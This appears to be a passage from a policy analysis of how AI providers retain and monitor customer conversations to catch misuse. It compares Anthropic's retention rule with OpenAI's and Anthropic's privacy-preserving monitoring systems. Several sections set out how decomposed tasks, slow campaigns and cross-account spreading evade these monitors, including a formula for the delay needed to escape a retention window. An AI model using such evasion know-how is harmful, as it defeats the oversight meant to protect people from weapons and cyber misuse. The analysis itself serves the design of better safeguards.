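The preservation order did not affect business customers with ZDR, because OpenAI had no logs of their requests to preserve. Under Anthropic's rule, a court could order the company to preserve data from similar customers, and the rule explicitly allows the company to keep data longer when the law requires it. A shorter retention window gives only limited protection against such orders. It reduces the amount of data that exists when an order arrives, but after that the stored data grows at the same rate whether the provider had been deleting it after seven days or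 after 90.

### The people a classifier flags by mistake

Because flagged conversations can stay in the store so much longer than others, they make up a growing share of it. Let f be the share of conversations that the classifiers flag. If the provider keeps every flagged conversation for 730 days and every other one for 30, then the flagged share of the store eventually settles at

730f / [730f + 30(1 − f)].

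If the classifiers flagged 1% of conversations, the flagged ones would make up a fifth of everything stored, and nearly all of those would be harmless if misuse is rare. Cunningham and colleagues measured a flag rate of 0.05% for their finished classifier on Anthropic's traffic. At that rate, flagged conversations would make up 1.2% of everything stored.

The actual figure for the covered models depends on what Anthropic counts as a flag. When Fable 5 came out, classifiers sent requests to a weaker model in up to 5% of sessions. At the 5% rate, keeping all of those sessions for two years would make them more than half of the stored data. Since Anthropic calls extended storage rare, diverting a request presumably does not count as a flag by itself. Whatever the figure, mistaken flags will fall mostly on people whose honest work resembles misuse, and a stranger may read what they wrote. This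 happened to scientists in Anthropic's biology cases, whom the company did not accuse of intending harm.

Human review also helps the people flagged, because a reviewer can clear someone whom a classifier would have blocked. According to Forrester, Anthropic said one purpose of keeping the data is to reduce false positives. Engineers who can examine past mistaken refusals are more likely to prevent similar ones.

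### Confidentiality and European data law

For some customers, a stored copy is a problem even if nobody reads it. A law firm working on a secret takeover has promised its client to keep the target's name confidential. If the announcement is three weeks away, deletion after 30 days comes too late to help. A hospital in the United States needs a special contract before it can pass patients' records to a supplier, and Anthropic allows customers with such contracts to use the covered models only in certain configurations. AI agents make these problems harder because an agent that works for days across a company's files and messages may send the provider a lot of information that nobody chose to send.

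The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main data law, protects information about identifiable people. It does not cover a secret formula or a takeover plan as such, and it does not forbid storing data for security. Willing therefore overstates the law in writing that storing proprietary data violates it. Article 5 allows a company to keep personal data in identifiable form for "no longer than is necessary" for its purpose. The law sets no number of days, and the company must justify the period it chooses.

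It is harder to settle whose purpose the storage serves. Normally the business customer decides why to process personal data, and the AI provider only follows instructions. If the provider keeps a copy to look for misuse, it arguably has its own purpose, and under Article 28 a supplier that decides the purposes of processing has the responsibilities of a data controller. The customer would then need a legal basis for giving the provider its clients' data for that purpose. Preventing serious crime may well be a good enough basis, but each customer's lawyers have to decide that for themselves. This helps explain why many businesses hesitated even though nobody had shown that the rule was illegal.

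### Questions that people stop asking

People who know that someone may read their questions may ask fewer of them. The legal scholar Jonathon Penney found such an effect in *Chilling Effects* (2016). Visits to Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects, which were legal to read, fell after June 2013, when Edward Snowden revealed how much internet traffic American intelligence agencies were collecting.

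A secret state programme is much more frightening than a company's safety log, so the effect of Anthropic's rule is probably smaller. The rule also changed nothing for individual subscribers, whose conversations Anthropic already kept. Still, people with honest questions about weapons, diseases or software flaws have the most reason to hold back, and they are also the most likely to be falsely flagged. If they take their questions to a downloadable model instead, the provider loses customers and the chance to learn what innocent questions on these subjects look like.

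Microsoft's restriction is the same reaction from a company, and it is easier to observe. Microsoft kept its staff on models with no data retention, so Anthropic gained no history of their requests.

### What 30 days buys

Suppose the colleague who wants to know Dana's salary asks for the team average on 1 March and for the average without her on 20 March. A provider that stores requests for 30 days can still compare the two. If he waits until April to ask the second question, the provider will have deleted the first. Anthropic can keep flagged material for up to two years, but in a true decomposition the first question contains nothing for a classifier to flag. The longer limit is therefore least useful for detecting split tasks, which is where a long request history is most needed.

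For these tasks the window mainly buys delay. If a monitor can recognise any two pieces of a forbidden task whenever it holds both, then a task with n pieces can escape a window of w days only by taking more than

(n − 1) × w

days. With six pieces, about the average in the DecompBench benchmark, and a window of 30 days, that comes to 150 days. Five months is a serious obstacle for a criminal who wants to exploit a software flaw before its maker repairs it. It matters much less to a patient group working on a weapon. Real monitors do not recognise every pair, so the true delay would be shorter.

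A slow campaign can remain visible if it is large. Someone who sends 300 related requests evenly over 300 days always has about 30 of them stored, which may be plenty for a monitor that compares accounts. The volume of the 2025 espionage campaign would have made it stand out even in a much shorter history. A 30-day window should therefore work well against large operations but poorly against small, slow ones.

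After an alarm, investigators can also search the month of stored traffic for the attackers' earlier sessions and other accounts, provided they save the relevant records before the deletion date.

Nothing above shows that 30 days is the best length. Tripling the window to 90 days would triple the minimum delay for the six-piece task to 450 days, but it would also triple the volume of ordinary conversations that a thief could copy or a court could order preserved. Because both grow in proportion to the window, a provider choosing a length needs evidence about how long real campaigns last and how many it would miss with a shorter history.

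Anthropic explains on its help pages why it keeps data, but not why it chose 30 days. Custom is a more likely explanation than the White House order on sharing new models with the government, which Forrester noticed has the same number. OpenAI's normal limit for deleted chats was also 30 days, while the order concerns access to models before release and has no obvious bearing on how long to store customers' prompts. The experiments on stateful monitors don't explain the choice either, because they measured memory in requests rather than days.

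Anthropic could supply the missing evidence by reporting, for each campaign it has disrupted, how far back investigators had to look before the separate requests formed a recognisable pattern. If a week was nearly always enough, the company could delete three quarters of the stored requests with little loss of safety. If the decisive requests were often two months old, Anthropic would be exposing its customers' data under the present rule without catching the campaigns the rule was meant for.

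## Monitoring without logs held by the provider

Many businesses could not accept Anthropic's 30-day retention rule because it left readable copies of their prompts with Anthropic. OpenAI and Anthropic have since each built a system that compares a customer's requests over time without giving the provider's staff access to the text. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previewed Private Safety Processing (PSP) on 19 August, and Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS) on 1 September. Both are for approved business customers. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* reports that consumer ChatGPT plans keep their existing data settings.

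### One request through each system

Suppose Dana's employer has a ZDR contract and runs its salary chatbot on a model from one of these companies. A colleague asks for the team average on Monday and for the average without Dana on Thursday. Convective's *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, a consultancy's summary of OpenAI's guide for customers, makes it possible to follow the first question through PSP:

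1. The model answers the question, and OpenAI's usual classifiers judge the exchange on its own.
2. If a classifier refers the exchange for more review, or a sampling policy selects it, PSP encrypts the question and answer and writes them to the employer's own cloud storage. The record expires after 30 days. OpenAI keeps an index entry that points to it, but no copy.
3. Automated software can later read this record together with others and look for a pattern.
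4. If it finds one, OpenAI learns the category and severity of the alert. The employer gets the full alert.
5. OpenAI decides whether to act against the account. The employer can investigate in its own systems and, if it wants to appeal, choose to show OpenAI the text.

EFS also puts the text in the employer's storage. Anthropic's software analyses a rolling window of traffic for signs of stolen credentials or serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons. When it finds something, it creates a "Safety Case" that contains no prompts or responses (Pogorelec, 2026, *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*). The employer's security team collects the case and investigates.

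| | PSP | EFS |
|---|---|---|
| Where the text is stored | Customer's cloud storage, or OpenAI's servers | Customer's cloud storage |
| Which exchanges are stored | Flagged or sampled ones | Apparently all |
| Who can control the keys | Customer | Customer |
| What reads the text | OpenAI's software | Software run by Anthropic, Amazon or Google |
| What the provider's staff learn | Category and severity | Not stated |
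| Who reviews a flag | Customer, though OpenAI decides on enforcement | Customer |

Anthropic charges nothing for EFS, but the customer pays its cloud company for storing and moving the data. Staff time may cost more. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that the customer now has to staff the alert queue. Neither company's announcement gives a false-alarm rate. For an employer with a million conversations a month, a rate of 0.05%, like that of Anthropic's exchange classifier, would mean 500 flags. Reviewing them at ten minutes each would take one person about half a month. At the 1.47% that Brown and colleagues measured for their cross-account monitor, the same employer would need about 15 people.

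OpenAI began rolling out PSP in phases on 22 September. It had promised a technical white paper that month, and its developer documentation now refers readers to the paper's Appendix A. Anthropic began rolling out EFS on 23 November, according to Europa Press' *Anthropic despliega Enterprise Frontier Safeguards para que las empresas guarden sus datos* (2026). Pogorelec describes it as a public beta on Anthropic's, Amazon's and Google's platforms, with Microsoft's still to come.

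### Which requests leave a record

For split tasks, what is stored matters more than where it is stored. A classifier would flag neither question about Dana's team, so PSP would store both only if it happened to sample both. If it sampled a share s of exchanges at random, the chance of that would be s², or 1% when s is 10%.

Longer tasks give the monitor more chances. For a task with six pieces, the probability that PSP stores at least two is

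1 − (1 − s)⁶ − 6s(1 − s)⁵,

or about 11% when s is 10%. To have an even chance of holding two pieces, OpenAI would need to sample more than a quarter of all traffic. Convective does not give the real rate.

OpenAI could compensate by having its classifiers refer anything slightly odd. PSP would then resemble Brown and colleagues' per-user buffer, which also depends on the pieces of a split task looking slightly suspicious.

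EFS seems better suited than PSP to detecting harmful tasks split into requests that each look harmless. Europa Press reports that customers have to keep their prompts and responses for 30 days, without limiting this to flagged ones. The software could then compare questions asked on different days, if its rolling window is long enough. Help Net Security noted that Anthropic had not disclosed the window's length when it announced the system. The employer also has to store a month of ordinary conversations, most of which PSP would not have recorded.

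### Software that can read what staff cannot

Both companies promise that their staff will not see the text. The September article *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* stresses that this is weaker than promising that their software cannot read it. Under ordinary ZDR, the provider's machines read a prompt to answer it and then discard it, but the new systems need to be able to open the prompt again days or weeks later.

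Customer-controlled keys do not remove this need. In OpenAI's general scheme for businesses, OpenAI encrypts the content with a data key, and the customer's key system encrypts that data key with a master key. OpenAI's software can read a record only after the customer's system decrypts the data key. The customer can refuse, but then the monitor cannot read the record either. As long as the monitor is working, some program has permission to read the text. Wells Fargo's security chief, Munish Kumar Sharma, described the arrangement in EFS accurately: "We keep custody of our data while Anthropic operates the detection."

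The privacy of the arrangement therefore depends on what that program sends out. If an alert contains only one of 30 categories and one of four severity levels, it can take 120 forms and carries at most log₂(120), or about 6.9 bits. What those bits reveal depends on how the provider defines the categories. An alert for "cyber misuse" would reveal almost nothing about a bank's business, but one for "discusses the takeover of a particular company" would give away the secret. Neither company has shown any sign of planning such a category, but *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* found in September that neither had published its specific criteria or an independent audit.

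Technology could let customers check some of this themselves. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, who heads the OpenAI team that builds private infrastructure, discusses confidential computing and remote attestation. In confidential computing, a processor keeps a program's memory encrypted so that even the machine's operator cannot read it. With remote attestation, the processor also signs a fingerprint of the program it is running. The employer's key system could release a key only to a program whose fingerprint the employer had approved, so an engineer at the provider could not quietly substitute a program that copied the text.

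Neither company's announcement mentions these techniques. Tetali lists software updates among the open problems. Misuse detectors need frequent changes, and each change produces a new fingerprint, so customers would have to inspect every version or approve it on trust. If the provider published the detector for inspection, attackers could study it too. Having an independent auditor examine each version in confidence would be a reasonable compromise, though customers would then have to trust the auditor.

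With EFS, a thief who wanted customers' text would have to break into each customer's storage separately and get the keys, instead of breaking into only Anthropic's storage. But the monitoring software needs access to many customers' records, so an intruder who took control of it might be able to use that access.

Courts pose a similar problem. OpenAI could not hand over a readable copy it did not have. But the employer may now hold a month of conversations that nobody stored before, and a court could demand them if the employer were sued. By September, neither company had addressed whether a court could also obtain them in a lawsuit against the AI company.

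### Patterns that cross customers

If the colleague asks both questions through his employer's chatbot, the same company stores both records, but if he asks one of them through a payroll contractor's chatbot instead, each company stores one record under its own keys.

OpenAI's announcement lists attackers who "coordinate across accounts" among the dangers that PSP should address, and Anthropic wants to correlate activity "across time and accounts". One organisation can have many accounts, so neither phrase shows whether the software compares activity from different organisations. In the example OpenAI gave reporters, described in The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*, a single person asks about a company's software in one conversation and about its defences in another.

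The software could compare the meaning of two customers' requests only by opening both customers' records together or by keeping something derived from them in a common store. In its description of OpenAI's index, Convective mentions only a reference to each record's location. If the index holds little else, OpenAI could use it to notice that many customers had alerts in the same hour, but not that their requests were parts of the same task.

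When customers use Claude through Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud, the cloud company runs the safeguards and all the data stays in its environment. A campaign that used both platforms and Anthropic's own would therefore leave traces with three companies. This division of the evidence predates EFS, because Anthropic's retention rule already left the data from those platforms with Amazon and Google.

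The loss may be modest in practice. Many of the large campaigns in Anthropic's reports used free or fraudulent accounts, and Anthropic can still store and compare requests from customers without special terms. Some of those campaigns were exposed by internet addresses and payment details, which are not part of the conversations, so a provider could still compare them even for customers with ZDR. Detection would be weakest against an attacker who stole credentials from several exempt companies and sent a few requests through each, because each company's monitor would cover only a small part of the campaign.

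### When the customer is the one misusing the model

Customer review works best when the customer is the victim. A bank's security team knows which employees have permission to test its systems, which Cisco Talos often could not determine from attackers' logs. If someone has stolen the bank's credentials, the team has a strong reason to stop the thief. It has the same reason to stop an AI agent that exceeds its instructions, for instance by exploiting a software flaw to get into an internal database. EFS is also meant to detect such behavior.

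These incentives disappear if the customer is responsible for the misuse. The platform behind Anthropic's chikungunya case, for example, used a service with ZDR. If such a platform had qualified for EFS, its operators would have received the alerts about its users. In its announcement, Anthropic does not say whether it receives the alerts too, or what it does if a customer ignores them. Anthropic does check organisations before admitting them, which should exclude many front companies, and its ordinary classifiers can still block individual requests.

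OpenAI keeps more control because it receives the category and severity and can restrict the account. The analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia, quoted in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), says the customer holds the case and the vendor holds the alert. But an alert alone is rarely enough to tell whether a customer did anything wrong. A criminal group and a legitimate security firm could both trigger a severe cyber alert, and both could say they had permission for the work. Without the conversation text, OpenAI has to believe the customer or act on a label that may be wrong. An honest firm can clear itself by sharing the conversation, but its duties to its clients may forbid that.

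OpenAI also reserves the right, in its developer documentation, to withdraw ZDR from particular customers for particular models after written notice. Under "Private Retention", OpenAI keeps encrypted logs on its own servers and excludes them from human review unless the law requires it. Under "Safety Retention", which OpenAI can impose when reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks, its staff may read conversations that classifiers flag. This is a sensible response to a customer who misuses the model, but it makes the promise of ZDR conditional. Because the customer receives notice, withdrawing ZDR is more useful for stopping further misuse than for catching someone unawares.

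The earlier records remain in the customer's storage. OpenAI requires customers to keep them for the full 30 days, and its index should make it possible to notice any missing records. A missing record would be suspicious, but it could not show what the conversation contained.

### Summaries, scores and vectors

A provider could also reduce the problem by keeping something less revealing than the text. Anthropic's 2024 system Clio was an early attempt to learn from use in aggregate. A Claude model summarises each conversation without identifying details, and Clio then groups similar summaries and describes each group. It drops groups with too few accounts or conversations, so an analyst might learn that thousands of people ask about average pay without learning anything about Dana's team.

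Clio's minimum group size hides any split task that involves only one or two accounts. Larger campaigns stay visible, but that use of Clio isn't always anonymous. To remove the accounts that were asking for search-engine keywords, investigators had to trace the group back to them. Clio also starts from stored conversations, so a provider with a zero-data-retention (ZDR) customer would have to summarize each conversation before discarding the text.

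Scores are an even smaller record. Under its ZDR agreements, Anthropic already keeps the results of its safety classifiers to enforce its rules. A list of scores can show that an account has sent 40 suspicious requests in a week, but it cannot be used to link the two questions about Dana's team, because both would get low scores and the scores would not record their subject. Scores can also reveal something about honest customers. If a drug company's requests suddenly scored high for dangerous biology, anyone who saw the scores could guess that it had started work on a pathogen.

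Vectors preserve much more of the meaning, so a monitor can use them to find related requests. TwinGate could in principle work from a history that contained only vectors and past verdicts. But if a student appealed a block, nobody could read the earlier request to check whether the resemblance was meaningful. Brown and colleagues' cross-account monitor needs text excerpts for its second model, so it could not run on vectors alone.

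Vectors also don't reliably hide what people wrote. Suppose a thief stole the vector for an employee's prompt, "Dana earns 80,000". If the thief had the same embedding model and guessed the form of the sentence, they could compute a vector for each plausible salary and look for a match. Longer or more unusual text would be harder to guess exactly, but a near match would still reveal its subject. The provider cannot remove that information without losing the ability to match requests by subject.

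A combined design could keep the text with each customer and the vectors with the provider. The provider's software would request access to the text only when vectors from different customers seemed related. This could let the provider compare customers' activity again and have a model check each match before anyone was blocked. It would also recreate a central store that a thief could search for information about every customer.
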